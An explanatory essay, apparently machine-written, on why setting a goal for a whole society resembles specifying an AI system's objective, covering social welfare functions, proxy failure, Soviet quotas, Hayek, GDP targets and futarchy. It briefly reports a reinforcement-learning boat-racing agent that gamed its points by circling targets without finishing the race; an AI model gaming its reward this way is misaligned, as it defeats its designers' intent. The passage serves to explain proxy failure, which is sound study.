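# Why asking what humanity should want runs into the problem of setting a goal for a society

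## What a goal for a society is, and how it resembles a goal for an AI system

A social objective is a statement of what a whole society should achieve, precise enough to rank possible outcomes. "Total consumption should be as high as possible" is a social objective, but "the country should flourish" is too vague to be one, because it leaves open whether a rich and unequal country is better than a poorer and more equal one. Scholars have worked on how to combine individual wishes into a collective choice since the eighteenth century, when Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda studied voting systems in France. The field is now called social choice theory.

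Developers have to tell an AI system what to aim at, and alignment is the task of making the system pursue the goal they intended. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates the technical half of this task (how to encode a goal so that the system reliably follows it) from the normative half (which goal to encode). He also distinguishes the modest ambition of tying AI to some plausible scheme of human values and avoiding unsafe outcomes from the larger ambition of aligning it with the best scheme for a whole society or the whole world. The larger ambition comes up whenever people discuss superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field, and it requires a social objective or a substitute for one.

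### Scores for societies and scores for machines

Economists often write a social objective as a social welfare function, a rule that turns every individual's preferences or well-being into one ranking or score for society. If u1, ..., un are the well-being levels of n people in some outcome, then W(u1, ..., un) is that outcome's score, and society should choose the outcome with the highest score. The utilitarian version adds up everyone's well-being, so W = u1 + ... + un. The maximin version, which economists associate with the philosopher John Rawls, depends only on the well-being of the worst-off person, so W = min(u1, ..., un).

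Maximising total well-being and maximin, which favours the policy whose worst-off person does best, can disagree even with only three people. If policy A gives them a well-being of 9, 9 and 2, and policy B gives them 6, 6 and 5, then A has the higher total, 20 to 17, but B is better under maximin, 5 to 2. No further fact about the policies will settle which one is better, because someone has to choose the rule, and that choice is a judgment about how much inequality matters.

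The numbers also need a common scale. Suppose the third person had used a scale ten times as long, so that her figures were 20 and 50. The sum would then favour B, by 62 to 38, and maximin would favour A, by 9 to 6, though nobody's life would have changed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, utilitarian sums require comparing different people's gains and losses, and maximin requires comparing their levels of well-being. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought such comparisons meaningless, and proved that without them no rule for ranking three or more options meets a short list of reasonable conditions. An aggregation rule is any procedure, such as a vote or an average, that combines many people's judgments into one result. A social welfare function is one kind of aggregation rule.

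An AI system's objective can take the same mathematical form. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the system to collect as much total reward as possible over the long run. Developers of language models seldom specify the reward by hand. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers. Developers train a separate reward model on those judgments to score outputs, then train the language model to earn high scores from the reward model. Developers may also write an AI constitution, a document that states how the system should behave and why, and use it in training.

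In both settings the number is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people care about. Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces, is a proxy for welfare, and a rater's approval is a proxy for a good answer. People adopt a proxy because, over some range, raising it also raises what it stands for. Proxy failure occurs when a further increase in the proxy lowers what it stands for. Goodhart's law is the popular name for this tendency, and AI researchers have proved that it must occur under certain conditions.

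How soon a system gets to that point depends on optimisation pressure, which is how hard and how widely it searches for ways to raise its score. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a system that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing video game, with the game's points as the reward. The system found that it could score highly by circling the targets that earned points, without ever finishing the race. A player that searched less widely might never have found this trick, and its points would then have remained a fair measure of how well it raced.

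### Why the written goal falls short of the intended one

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a computer scientist and a scholar of law and economics, argue that gaps like the one in the boat race are routine and largely unavoidable. They compare a reward function with a contract between someone who delegates a task and someone who does it. A complete contract would fix the second party's reward for every action in every state of the world, but in practice nobody can write one. "Deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" looks complete, yet neither side means it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

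Contracts are incomplete for reasons that also apply to the goals set for AI systems and to the national targets that legislatures write. Drafters cannot think of everything, and thinking of more takes time and money. They leave out some things that matter because no court could verify them, much as an AI system's goals can leave out things that no known training method can instil. Drafters also leave some gaps on purpose, because they expect to know more later and would rather renegotiate, or let a judge decide, than bind themselves now.

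If a school pays its teachers by test scores, they spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. Economists who study contracts have found that a fixed salary may therefore serve the school better than a bonus for test scores. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw the same lesson for AI, where a strong reward for the measurable part of a task can degrade the rest.

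Incomplete contracts between people nevertheless work tolerably well, and the two authors use an example to explain why. A worker paid only for carrying boxes across a room will walk around a vase in her way, even though her contract doesn't mention vases, because law, custom and her own sense of shame supply the missing term. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. They conclude that an aligned system must be able to read a community's norms as the worker does. Language models have since gone some way towards this. Stańczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) apply the contract comparison to these models in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*. They note that the models absorb many signals about norms from their training text, though mostly Western ones. They also warn against taking the comparison too literally, since a contract presupposes clearly defined parties.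 That warning matters for a society's goal, because everyone in the society is giving the instruction at once.

### A town that maximises health

A town might instruct its government to maximise residents' health. The government needs a way to measure progress, so it tries to reduce the number of days residents spend in hospital each year. At first, the town repairs its water pipes and opens a clinic, and the number falls because residents are healthier. Once the easy improvements run out, the quickest ways to lower the number are to discharge patients early, close wards, and pay chronically ill residents to move out of town. Hospital days keep falling while health gets worse. This is called proxy failure, and it can happen even when officials act in good faith, if they keep looking for ways to lower the number.

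Even if the town could measure health perfectly, its residents would still disagree about what health is worth. One would give up a year of life to go on smoking, and another would rather spend the clinic's budget on the school. A third puts health above everything but means freedom from pain, while her neighbour means a long life. The goal "maximise health" favours health in every trade-off with other goods, and any other weighting needs a rule for combining residents' preferences, under which some residents lose. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield make the general point that no coherent social welfare function can be based only on people's own assessments of their utility. Somebody has to make collective judgments about which values to pursue, and the outcome will conflict with some people's values.

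Suppose the town also holds a fair vote on the weighting, and the winning plan requires a yearly injection for every adult. Two hundred residents refuse it, some on religious grounds and some because they think that what enters their bodies is their own business. These residents are dissenters, people who reject the goal or plan that a society or an AI system is pursuing. The town can force them to comply, or it can exempt them and accept less health than its objective requires. If it forces them, they have to take an injection they object to, whereas residents who lose a vote on the school budget have to live with a worse school.

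The difficulties also make one another worse. Each exemption hurts the town's figures, so a government held responsible for those figures has a motive to put more pressure on the dissenters or to stop counting them.

### Direct and social alignment

Suppose the town buys an AI system to run the plan. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, ask whose goals such a system serves. A system is directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of how it affects anyone else. It is socially aligned if it pursues society's broader goals and takes into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The two differ because of externalities, which are effects on people who did not agree to them and are not compensated. In one of their examples, Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network, and it increases political polarisation. The same software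 with the same effects can be either kind of failure, depending on how Mark responds. If the polarisation dismays him, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he sees it and changes nothing, social alignment has failed.

Direct alignment is hard, but there is an operator to consult. Social alignment requires someone to say how much polarisation to accept for the sake of users' enjoyment, because Korinek and Balwit allow a system to have harmful side effects as long as the balance of benefits and harms is the one society would choose. A statement of that balance is a social objective. In their ideal case, society has a complete ranking of all the relevant choices and builds and controls the system itself, so social alignment becomes direct alignment with society as the operator. A perfect altruist who controlled the system would do equally well as long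 as her idea of what society wants matched what it does want. Korinek and Balwit write that she would become a dictator if the two differed.

Korinek and Balwit think a complete ranking is unattainable and propose a partial one instead. People may agree that A is better than both B and C but disagree over B and C. A socially aligned system must then never choose B or C when A is available. Rights similarly fix certain entitlements and leave other choices open. But a partial ranking gives no guidance where people disagree, and a system that has to act will act there anyway. Korinek and Balwit suggest extending the ranking by accepting near-universal agreement instead of unanimity, but each such relaxation overrules a few more dissenters. They also expect larger groups to agree on less, which leaves humanity as a whole with the least guidance.

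Another substitute does without the ranking. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes governing AI agents through contracts, and cites doubts that a reward or utility function can capture even one person's values, let alone combine many people's. The parties to a contract don't need a common goal. But contracts do less for people outside them, who by definition bear the externalities.

### Plural values

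Some of the residents' disagreement may come from the nature of value itself. Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values which conflict and cannot all be reduced to one. Monists hold that friendship, liberty and health matter only because they contribute to a single value, such as happiness. Pluralists reply that a person can choose rightly and still have reason to regret what she gave up, which would be odd if she had just chosen more of a good over less of it. Pluralism does not by itself rule out a social welfare function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006), some pluralists think that people can still compare distinct values, while others think that certain values cannot be ranked at all. If the second group is right, any score that trades those values against each other is arbitrary.

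Pluralism is easy to confuse with relativism. Relativists hold that right and wrong are products of differing conventions and have authority only in the context that produced them (Baghramian and Carter, *Relativism*, 2025). Pluralists, by contrast, accept rational limits on what can count as a moral value (Weinstock, *Moral pluralism*, 1998), so they can say that it would be wrong under any convention for a town to maximise its residents' suffering.

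If residents quarrel because they do not know whether the injection prevents strokes, a medical trial can help. Berlin (1969), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, observed that when people agree on ends, the only questions left are about means, which he called technical. But residents who accept every result of the trial and still put liberty above health do not lack medical facts. A monist may reply that they are ignorant of the right weighting of liberty and health, which enough reflection would reveal. This reply matters because a more intelligent machine is a plausible remedy for ignorance but a much less obvious one for a conflict between values.

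### A comparison that needs testing

There is an obvious reason to doubt that a society's goal resembles an AI system's goal. An AI system may be a single optimiser, with one objective and one process searching for ways to raise it, but a society usually is not. The town council sets the hospital target, but nurses, judges, newspapers and voters have their own aims, and any of them may stop the early discharges. Much of the knowledge a central optimiser would need is also scattered among these people, a point the economist Friedrich Hayek made against central planning.

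Even without a single optimiser, a society can behave roughly as if it had an objective that few of its members would vote for. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) traces how a person's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement metric in a recommendation system, then a count of daily active users in the company that runs it, then quarterly revenue in the market. Nobody chose revenue as society's goal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recall a purer case from economic theory, in which perfectly competitive and complete markets reach the outcome that would maximise a social welfare function that weights people in proportion to what they owned at the start. No trader pursues that function, though real markets are neither perfect nor complete.

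The agents also differ. A human official has private interests and needs incentives, whereas an AI system and its designer in principle share one goal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that this advantage disappears once the system's reward differs from what the designer values, because each then does better by its own measure at the other's expense. The parallel is therefore likely to be closest where one body, such as a ministry with a target, has both a score and the power to act on it, and weakest where many bodies can obstruct one another. AI could make the parallel closer if nurses, judges and newspapers all came to rely on the same system.

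## The central economic plan

The Soviet Union made the fullest historical attempt to run a society on one stated plan. From the late 1920s its government owned almost every factory, and officials in Moscow decided what the country would produce and who would get the materials. Because one authority set the targets and could enforce them, the Soviet Union came closer than any other society to being a single optimiser. Planners had to decide what the country should produce in the first place, and better targets would not have solved that problem. It was harder than the problem that popular criticism mostly concerns, which is that managers gamed their targets.

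### How the targets worked

*Forging Success* (Harrison, 2009) describes how the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, set priorities, which planners turned into quotas for ministries and regions. The ministries and regions then divided their quotas among factories, farms and offices. A quota might be in roubles at fixed prices or in physical units such as tonnes. A manager's rewards and reputation depended largely on the ratio of output to quota.

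The quotas did not specify most goods individually. According to Merchants and Mechanics' *An Economic History of Russia* (2017), a blog history that draws on economic historians, the country had 12 million identifiable goods, but an annual plan matched supply with use for fewer than 30,000. The plan included millions of others only as part of larger categories and left out millions more. A factory could meet its quota for men's footwear by making casual shoes while workers went short of boots.

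Western economists called these measures success indicators, and the economic historian Alec Nove devoted a 1958 article to them, *The problem of "success indicators" in Soviet industry*. Each unit rewarded a different kind of waste. A quota in tonnes encouraged heavy products, and a quota in roubles encouraged expensive materials. Haulage firms with quotas in tonne-kilometres gained by carrying heavy goods long distances. When planners set the target for plate glass in square metres, managers made the panes too thin.

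In October 1950 the party newspaper Pravda reported that engineers at the Verkh-Isetskiy steel plant in the Urals wanted to roll thinner sheet, which would stretch the metal further and work better in transformers and motors. The directors preferred thick sheet because the plant earned its money by the tonne. The report appears in English in the CIA's *Ural, Eastern Steel Plants Exceed Plans, Meet Orders for Power Projects* (1950), a digest of Soviet newspapers that the agency marked as unevaluated. Time's *Pitfalls In the Planning* relayed a similar story about the chemical industry, which reportedly could not replace its corroding iron pipes with plastic ones because pipe quotas were in tonnes, and any factory that switched to the lighter product would have fallen behind. Soviet censors passed such stories only when they suited official policy, so press reports are better evidence that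 the practice existed than of how common it was.

The most famous example, a Soviet nail factory, is probably a legend. In the usual version, the factory has a quota by number and makes huge numbers of tiny nails, and when Moscow changes the quota to weight, it makes a few enormous ones. The satirical magazine Krokodil printed a cartoon, usually dated to 1954, in which a manager shows off a giant nail hanging from a crane. In 1957 the American magazine Newsweek reported a milder version as fact, about a factory on the Volga that made only small nails, then only large ones, and never medium ones. The Newsweek story may be based on a real factory, but it lacks a supporting Soviet document, so the steel plant is the better example.

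Managers could also meet a quota by lying about it. Russians called the fictional goods that managers added to their reports *pripiski*. Harrison found that after a secret decree against the practice in 1946, Soviet courts tried 249 people in four months and convicted 242. Former officials later told researchers that false reporting was widespread but usually small, because large lies were dangerous. Nove argued that managers cheated about equally from year to year, so Soviet growth rates were roughly right even if the output levels were not. Stephen Shenfield, another specialist, replied that cheating probably increased when plans were more ambitious. If he was right, the figures were least reliable when Moscow set the most ambitious plans, as one would expect of a proxy under rising optimisation pressure.

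The main problem may have been allocation rather than managers gaming their quotas. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014) takes this view in discussing *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's novel about Soviet planners in the 1950s and 1960s. Even with honest managers and perfect quotas, someone would still have had to decide which factory should get the steel.

### Kantorovich and the missing objective

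The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had a method for such decisions, called linear programming. A planner gives each good a weight, and the method finds the quantities that give the highest total score without using more of any input than the country has. If x1, ..., xn are the quantities and c1, ..., cn the weights, the score is c1x1 + ... + cnxn.

Suppose a factory makes blankets and coats. A blanket takes two units of wool and one of labour, a coat takes one of wool and two of labour, and the factory has 120 units of each input. If a blanket and a coat are worth one point each, the best plan is 40 of each. If a blanket is worth three points and a coat one, the best plan is 60 blankets and no coats. Each plan is the best one for its weights, but the calculation doesn't show which weights to use.

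This gap is central to the statistician Cosma Shalizi's essay *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012). Shalizi notes that Kantorovich sidestepped it by maximising the output of a "given assortment", in which the planners have already fixed the proportions. The factory should make 40 blankets and 40 coats if the plan calls for one blanket per coat, but 48 blankets and 24 coats if it calls for two, so whoever fixes the proportions has made the same choice in another form.

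According to Spufford, the economists around Kantorovich hoped to replace detailed orders with prices, which the state would calculate before letting factories trade. These would be shadow prices, where the price of an input is the amount one more unit of it would add to the plan's score. But shadow prices depend on the weights too. When blankets and coats are worth one point each, an extra unit of wool adds a third of a point. When a blanket is worth three points, an extra unit of wool adds one and a half points and extra labour adds nothing, because half of the labour is already idle.

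A firm aims at profit, so it can weight each product by its market price. Shalizi argues that planners of a whole economy cannot do this because they set the prices themselves. Money is also a claim on goods that other people produce, so an economy that maximised its own profit would only accumulate claims on itself. Ferris and Wright, who specialise in optimisation, write in *The Natural Order and Divine Law of Optimization* that it works well when people have clear goals, but that people often misuse it when they cannot say precisely what they want to optimise.

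Voting would not supply the weights either. Citizens could vote on a summary of the plan, with totals for housing, food and so on. But officials would then have to fill in millions of details, and Shalizi points out that those details express preferences as much as the totals do. A dictator could not supply the weights, because one person has no real preference between most pairs of goods.

### Hayek on the ranking that does not exist

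In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek argued that nobody could supply the weights needed to plan for a whole society. He starts from phrases such as "the general welfare", which sound like goals but do not settle what to do in any particular case. People's welfare depends on many goods, which a country can provide in countless combinations. To direct all of the country's resources by a single plan, the planner has to know how much each need of each person counts against every other. Hayek calls this full set of weights a complete ethical code.

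No society has such a ranking, he continues, and people do not notice because they rarely need one. Each person decides how to use her own money and time, and shared moral rules only limit what she may do. Few people have ever had to decide whether one stranger's spectacles matter more than another stranger's coal. Once the state owns all resources, it has to answer a vast number of such questions, on which people have either no views or conflicting ones. No single person could compile the ranking either, since even the most generous person can grasp only a tiny part of what others need.

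A majority can favour planning without agreeing on a plan. Hayek compares this to a group of people who commit themselves to a journey without agreeing where to go, and who may all end up on one that most of them dislike. Suppose a parliament has three equal parties, and each prefers its own plan to no plan, but no plan to either of the others. Every member wants a plan, but in a vote against having no plan, each party's proposal loses by two to one. Parliament cannot assemble a compromise clause by clause either, because the parts of a plan depend on one another. Making more tractors, for example, requires steel that must be taken from other uses.

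Parliament therefore hands the task to experts, who, Hayek concludes, will inevitably impose their own ranking of aims on everyone else. A general is given a single aim and chooses only the means, but economic planners also have to choose between aims. Their choices affect much more than what people usually call economic matters. A dissenter who wants to print a newspaper needs paper, and someone who wants to open a chapel needs a building. Under a single plan, each has to persuade the planner that her purpose deserves those resources.

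People often confuse this argument with another that Hayek published a year later. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) is about facts scattered among millions of people, such as which machine is idle or which ship has room for more cargo. Much of this knowledge is too local and short-lived to enter the statistics that reach a central office. Prices spread the information people need. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why.

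For Hayek, these scattered facts include how important each person's ends are to her. A planner who somehow learned them all would fully answer his 1945 argument, but would still have to decide whose wants came first, which is the problem *The Road to Serfdom* raises.

### Whether AI revives planning

AI could help a planner with computation, with knowledge, and with the ranking, but not equally.

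Planning an economy takes an enormous amount of computation. According to Shalizi, the best general methods need a number of steps proportional to (m + n)^1.5 × n^2 × log(1/ε), where n is the number of quantities to choose, m the number of constraints and ε the error that the planner will accept. If m grows in proportion to n, a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long. He generously supposes that a computer could plan 12 million goods in one second. But the plan has to treat the same good in different places as different goods, because a coat in Smolensk is no use to a buyer in Moscow. With a thousand places, the computation would take roughly a thousand years.

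This obstacle looks the least permanent. A computer a thousand times faster would compute the plan in a year, and ten doublings of speed would make computers that fast. Under harsher assumptions, with a million places and no extra time to compute the answer, Shalizi estimated in 2012 that it would take almost seventy doublings, or a little over a century at the historical pace. Fixed costs are a different kind of difficulty. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs much the same whether it is empty or full, and nobody has a fast general method for solving problems with many such costs.

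Defenders of computerised planning can reply that these figures describe the hardest cases, and that a real economy may be easier to plan. Shalizi accepts that this is possible but doubts it, because almost every industry competes for the same labour. Defenders can also point out that large-scale planning already exists. Shalizi cites the economist Herbert Simon's remark that a visitor from Mars, looking down on even a capitalist country, would see mostly large organisations, with market transactions as thin lines between them. Mandel (1986), in *In Defence of Socialist Planning*, a Marxist reply to Nove, likewise insisted on starting from the elements of a new society that are already growing rather than from an ideal. *Optimizing things in the USSR*, a later essay, ends with the question of whether the technical problems that brought down the Soviet Union would matter as much in future.

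AI also weakens the 1945 argument. Machines and shops now record much that a Soviet ministry never learned, and an AI system could question every foreman and customer in ordinary language. It could let local copies of itself make decisions based on what they found. People would still have reasons to mislead a planner who controlled their supplies, and Shalizi sees no good mathematical remedy for that. But a system that cross-checked every delivery would at least catch more *pripiski* (falsified output reports) than Stalin's courts did.

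Defenders of planning can best answer the ranking problem by borrowing from the market. The state could give everyone a similar income, let people buy what they liked, and have the AI system produce more of whatever sold out. Shoppers' choices would then set the weights for consumer goods, and no official would have to decide how much towels matter relative to toothpaste. This would also provide the user feedback that Shalizi thinks any workable plan needs. Defenders can add that markets already rank people's wants, and do so unfairly, because they count only demand backed by money, so a rich person's whim can outweigh a poor person's hunger, as Shalizi complains.

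Equal incomes may well be a better choice of weights, but they are still a choice. A person's purchases show how she trades one good against another with the income she has, but not how large each person's income should be, how much the country should invest for people not yet born, or how much it should spend on defence and clean air, which nobody buys alone. Even if an AI system predicted everyone's opinion on these questions very accurately, it would have millions of conflicting rankings, and someone would have to choose the rule for combining them. If the system chose the rule, it would take the place of Hayek's experts, and it would depend less than they did on officials and managers who could refuse to carry out the plan.

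### Values without a common scale

Hayek held that only partial rankings exist, because each ranking belongs to one mind, and no mind can take in everyone's needs. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) attributes the problem to the values themselves. It relies on Berlin's claim that basic values such as liberty, equality and mercy are incommensurable, meaning no common measure exists for ranking them. A utility function ranks every pair of outcomes, so it cannot represent human values completely if some pairs have no ranking. Its designer has to invent weights, leave some values out, or let the weights shift with the context until the system's choices contradict one another.

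Spizzirri's example is an online content moderation system that has to balance free expression, users' safety, cultural sensitivity and factual accuracy. Engineers commonly give each a weight and maximise the sum, much as Kantorovich's planners would. On Spizzirri's reading of Berlin, better research could not improve the weights, because there are no correct ones. Hayek's difficulty comes from the number of people and needs a plan has to cover, so it would vanish for someone living alone on an island. Berlin's difficulty would remain, since a single person can be torn between justice and mercy. But the conclusion that there are no correct weights depends on a strong version of Berlin's view. Some pluralists believe that people can compare distinct values case by case. If so, a ranking may exist even though no single value underlies it.

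Many engineers would answer that a system can choose sensibly with an incomplete ranking. It can discard every plan that is worse than another in some respect and better in none. In the blanket factory, this rules out making 30 of each, because 40 of each is possible. The remaining plans are called the Pareto frontier. Spizzirri accepts this as an improvement but thinks it only postpones the problem, because the system must still act on one plan. It then has to apply hidden weights, pick arbitrarily or ask a human every time, and Spizzirri holds that a system that picks arbitrarily can no longer be called aligned.

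That verdict seems too harsh. If two plans truly have no ranking, picking either one doesn't contradict any correct judgment about which is better. A system that never picks a discarded plan has respected as much of a ranking as there is. Plural values therefore still allow rational choice, but they leave a central planner with very little guidance. The factory's frontier stretches from 60 blankets and no coats to 60 coats and no blankets. A whole country's frontier would include plans that keep one region warm and leave another cold, and plans that do the reverse. A planner who picks one of these plans decides who goes cold, even though her ranking doesn't require that choice.

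Democracies pass a budget every year without ranking every goal. A parliament compares a few proposals, many of them small changes to last year's spending, and votes. This is consistent with Hayek's view that planning all of a society's resources requires a complete ranking, since he expected majorities to form where the alternatives are limited. A budget leaves people free to spend the rest of their income as they wish. It also lets parliament correct mistakes gradually, an approach the philosopher Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering.

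Modern public spending is evidence against Hayek's view of how far a state can safely go. He thought that because German public authorities controlled more than half of the national income by 1928, they indirectly controlled almost all of economic life. Public spending in France has been around half of national output or more for decades, and France is still a democracy with a large private economy. Much of the money goes on pensions and benefits, which the recipients spend as they like, so a large budget need not amount to a single plan.

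Spizzirri's argument is directed at specifications that no longer change in response to the process they govern. A democratic budget is revised every year and can still respond in this way, because voters who dislike it can remove the government that passed it. Soviet officials also redrew their plan every year, but the new plan did not have to reflect complaints from the people who lived under the old one, and a worker who needed boots could not remove the planners.

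## Governing by a number: GDP and futarchy

Few governments today set factory quotas, but nearly all watch GDP. GDP avoids one problem with Soviet quotas because statisticians value most goods at the prices buyers pay, so thick steel counts for more than thin steel only if buyers will pay more for it. But most public services have no market price, so statisticians value them at what they cost to provide. A government can therefore raise GDP by spending more on them, whether or not the spending does any good.

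Simon Kuznets, the economist behind the first official estimates of US national income, warned against using such a figure to judge a nation's welfare. The US Senate requested the estimates during the Depression. National income is a measure closely related to GDP. According to the acknowledgments in the US Department of Commerce's *National Income, 1929-32* (1934), Kuznets was in full charge of the work and responsible for the text. He told Congress that year that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income", according to the Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP*.

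Kuznets also knew that his measure of national income left out the satisfaction people get from their own economic activity. *“National Income” in the Encyclopaedia Of the Social Sciences* (Columbia University Press) extended the idea of national income to include that satisfaction. Nobody could measure it, so he used cruder quantities, the income people received and consumed.

### Officials who answer for growth

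China's government sets a national target for GDP growth each year, provinces and cities set their own, and the Communist Party takes growth into account when it promotes local officials. The economy grew by 5.2% in 2023 and 5.0% in 2024, very close to the official target of 5% (Chang, 2025). The match could come from realistic targets, efforts to reach them or false figures.

*Chasing or cheating?* (Chen, Qiao and Zhu, 2021) used satellite images to detect false GDP figures. Economic activity produces light at night, and county officials cannot alter the images, so a county whose reported output runs well ahead of its lights has probably inflated its figures. The paper then compared counties whose leaders changed at the local party congresses of 2006 and 2007 with counties whose leaders stayed. It used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in apparent manipulation in one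 group from the change in the other over the same period. This removes permanent differences between the groups and any trend they share. Officials early in their tenure, who could expect a better chance of promotion, manipulated GDP more. The lights are a rougher guide to how much more, since a county that replaces a steelworks with offices may emit less light even as its output grows.

Companies also help inflate the figures. *GDP growth and earnings management* compares Chinese firms in provinces whose growth lags behind the national rate or the average of neighbouring provinces with firms elsewhere in the country. Firms in lagging provinces were more likely to inflate their revenues, produce more than they needed and delay recording losses on their assets. The manipulation that the study attributes to growth incentives came to about 0.5% of GDP. The effect was stronger among firms owned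 by local governments, in provinces with younger governors, and in the years just before provincial officials changed posts. Firms in weak provinces might also manipulate their accounts for other reasons, such as to reassure banks, but that would not explain why the governor's age mattered.

The two studies agree on the motive but differ on when it is strongest. Chen and his colleagues found the most manipulation early in a county official's tenure, while the other study found that provincial firms did the most just before a change of officials. Both may be right, since they looked at different levels of government and different kinds of manipulation.

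Officials can also raise GDP without falsifying anything. SCCEI, a Stanford University centre that studies the Chinese economy, gives figures on this in its brief *How China’s GDP Targets Shape Its Economy*. Each percentage point by which local growth falls short of its target goes with extra infrastructure investment worth about 0.4% of provincial GDP, extra land sales worth 0.07% and extra local government debt worth 0.76%. A province with a GDP of 1 trillion yuan that missed its target by two points would invest about 8 billion yuan more in infrastructure and borrow about 15 billion more. Across the country, such interventions added local debt equal to 14% of China's GDP.

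Some of those roads and railways are surely useful, but the spending counts towards GDP in the year it happens whether or not they are, and the debt is never subtracted. Local targets rise more in booms than they fall in slowdowns, which suggests that officials set ambitious targets to impress their superiors and then borrow to meet them.

### Thirty-one indicators and no headline

The United Nations is trying to get governments to look beyond GDP. In 2024 its member states asked for a limited set of indicators to complement GDP, and in May 2025 the Secretary-General appointed economists and statisticians to a High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP to propose them. The group's report, *Counting What Counts* (2026), sets out a dashboard of 31 indicators. Countries already collect close to half of them for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Fourteen describe people's lives now, including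 healthy life expectancy, homicides, life satisfaction and the share of people who felt lonely for much of the previous day. Six cover inequality and poverty. Another six cover what a country passes on to the future, such as its natural assets and the trust between its people, and the other five cover peace, human rights and the planet.

The group accepts that some things, such as torture and forced disappearances, "cannot be meaningfully reduced to metrics", so the indicators need legal safeguards and qualitative monitoring alongside them.

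Anyone using a dashboard also has to weigh its indicators against each other, for example to judge whether a country is better off when life expectancy and loneliness both rise. The group regards GDP's narrowness as part of its strength, because a single figure is easy to compare and report. It recommended developing a few headline indicators alongside GDP, but its members could not agree on which.

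One option the group considered was to adjust household income per person for inequality. Suppose country A has an average income of $30,000 and very unequal incomes, while B has $25,000 and fairly equal ones. A formula might cut A's figure to $25,000 and raise B's to about $29,200, putting B ahead. If statisticians applied only half of each adjustment to the same data, A would lead by $27,500 to about $27,100. The group acknowledges that the size of the adjustment depends on how much a society dislikes inequality.

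The other option would lower the figure further wherever health, the environment or another good fell short of a benchmark, which requires a weight for each good. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP reviews several ways to set the weights. Statistical methods can derive them from patterns in the data, but they hide the value judgments. Equal weights, which the UN's Human Development Index gives to its components, are easy to explain but "essentially arbitrary". Experts or the public can choose the weights by deliberating, but the result depends on who takes part and how the question is framed. Researchers can also estimate weights from people's preferences, for example from how strongly health and income each predict life satisfaction, but preferences are hard to measure.

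Governments have not settled the matter either. The United Nations (2026) timeline of the talks records more than 160 submissions to a discussion paper, which went to member states in September 2026. Some contributors wanted no headline number, some a few, and others a single composite index. On 10 November 2026 Spain and Malaysia, which lead the talks, released a roadmap towards a General Assembly resolution. Mexico has already mapped 21 of the 31 indicators, and Britain tracks 59 of its own through the Treasury's guidance on public spending.

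A dashboard puts little pressure on officials to optimise any one indicator, as long as no official's promotion depends on a composite score. But it may also have little influence. People the expert group consulted warned that GDP would remain the default if the framework were too complex. GDP figures also come out every quarter, while several of the dashboard's indicators arrive two to four years late.

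### Voting on values and betting on policies

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, would have a nation choose one number and give it far more power than GDP has ever had. In his short manifesto *Futarchy*, Hanson observes that countries keep adopting policies that hurt almost everyone in them, even though some people knew beforehand that the policies were bad. He argues that putting those people in charge would not work for long, because they might govern for their own benefit and would soon stop being the relevant experts. He proposes instead that citizens decide what they want and use betting markets to choose the policies for achieving it.

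Under futarchy, elected representatives would first define a measure of national welfare that statisticians can calculate after the fact. Hanson thinks that GDP might be good enough to begin with, and that representatives could improve on it by including happiness, health, leisure, inequality and the environment. He would use the same measure for almost all big decisions. Anyone could then propose a policy, and if prices in a betting market clearly implied that it would raise expected welfare, the policy would become law.

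Traders make this estimate by placing bets that the exchange cancels if a condition isn't met. Suppose the measure is an index, and someone proposes abolishing tariffs. The exchange opens two markets in a contract that will pay one dollar for every point of the index in 2040. Trades in the first market stand only if the proposal becomes law, and trades in the second stand only if it does not. If the contract costs $104 in the first market and $101 in the second, traders expect abolition to add three points, so the proposal becomes law. The exchange then refunds everyone who traded in the second market. Trades in the first stand until 2040, when a person who paid $104 makes six dollars if the index is at 110 and loses four if it is at 100.

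Traders have to back their opinions with money, so people who know little have a reason to keep quiet, and anyone who spots a mistaken price can profit by correcting it. Hanson lists cases in which markets made better forecasts than the alternatives. Orange juice futures improved on government weather forecasts for Florida, and internal betting markets at Hewlett Packard predicted printer sales better than the company's official forecasts. But these cases involve short-run questions with clear answers, so they are much weaker evidence that markets can predict a law's effects on a whole country over fifteen years.

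The writer Sunil Suri put this worry and nine others to Hanson, who answered them in *Response to Suri Re Futarchy*. Hanson replies that every form of government relies on guesses about distant consequences, and he sees no reason why market estimates should be less accurate. If rich people trade to get a law they want, he argues, other traders profit by betting against them, which makes prices more accurate.

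Suri also asked how anyone could tell which of several policies had caused a change in the measure. Hanson thinks nobody needs to, because the two prices already compare expected welfare with and without the policy. But that comparison can mislead if a policy's adoption reveals other information about future welfare. Suppose officials can block an emergency tax and will let it through only when they privately know that a recession is coming. Traders would then expect low welfare whenever the tax passes, even if the tax helps, so the market would reject it. Futarchy can reduce this problem by giving officials no say after the market has set the prices, but then nobody can stop a law that traders have misjudged.

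### What people would put in the measure

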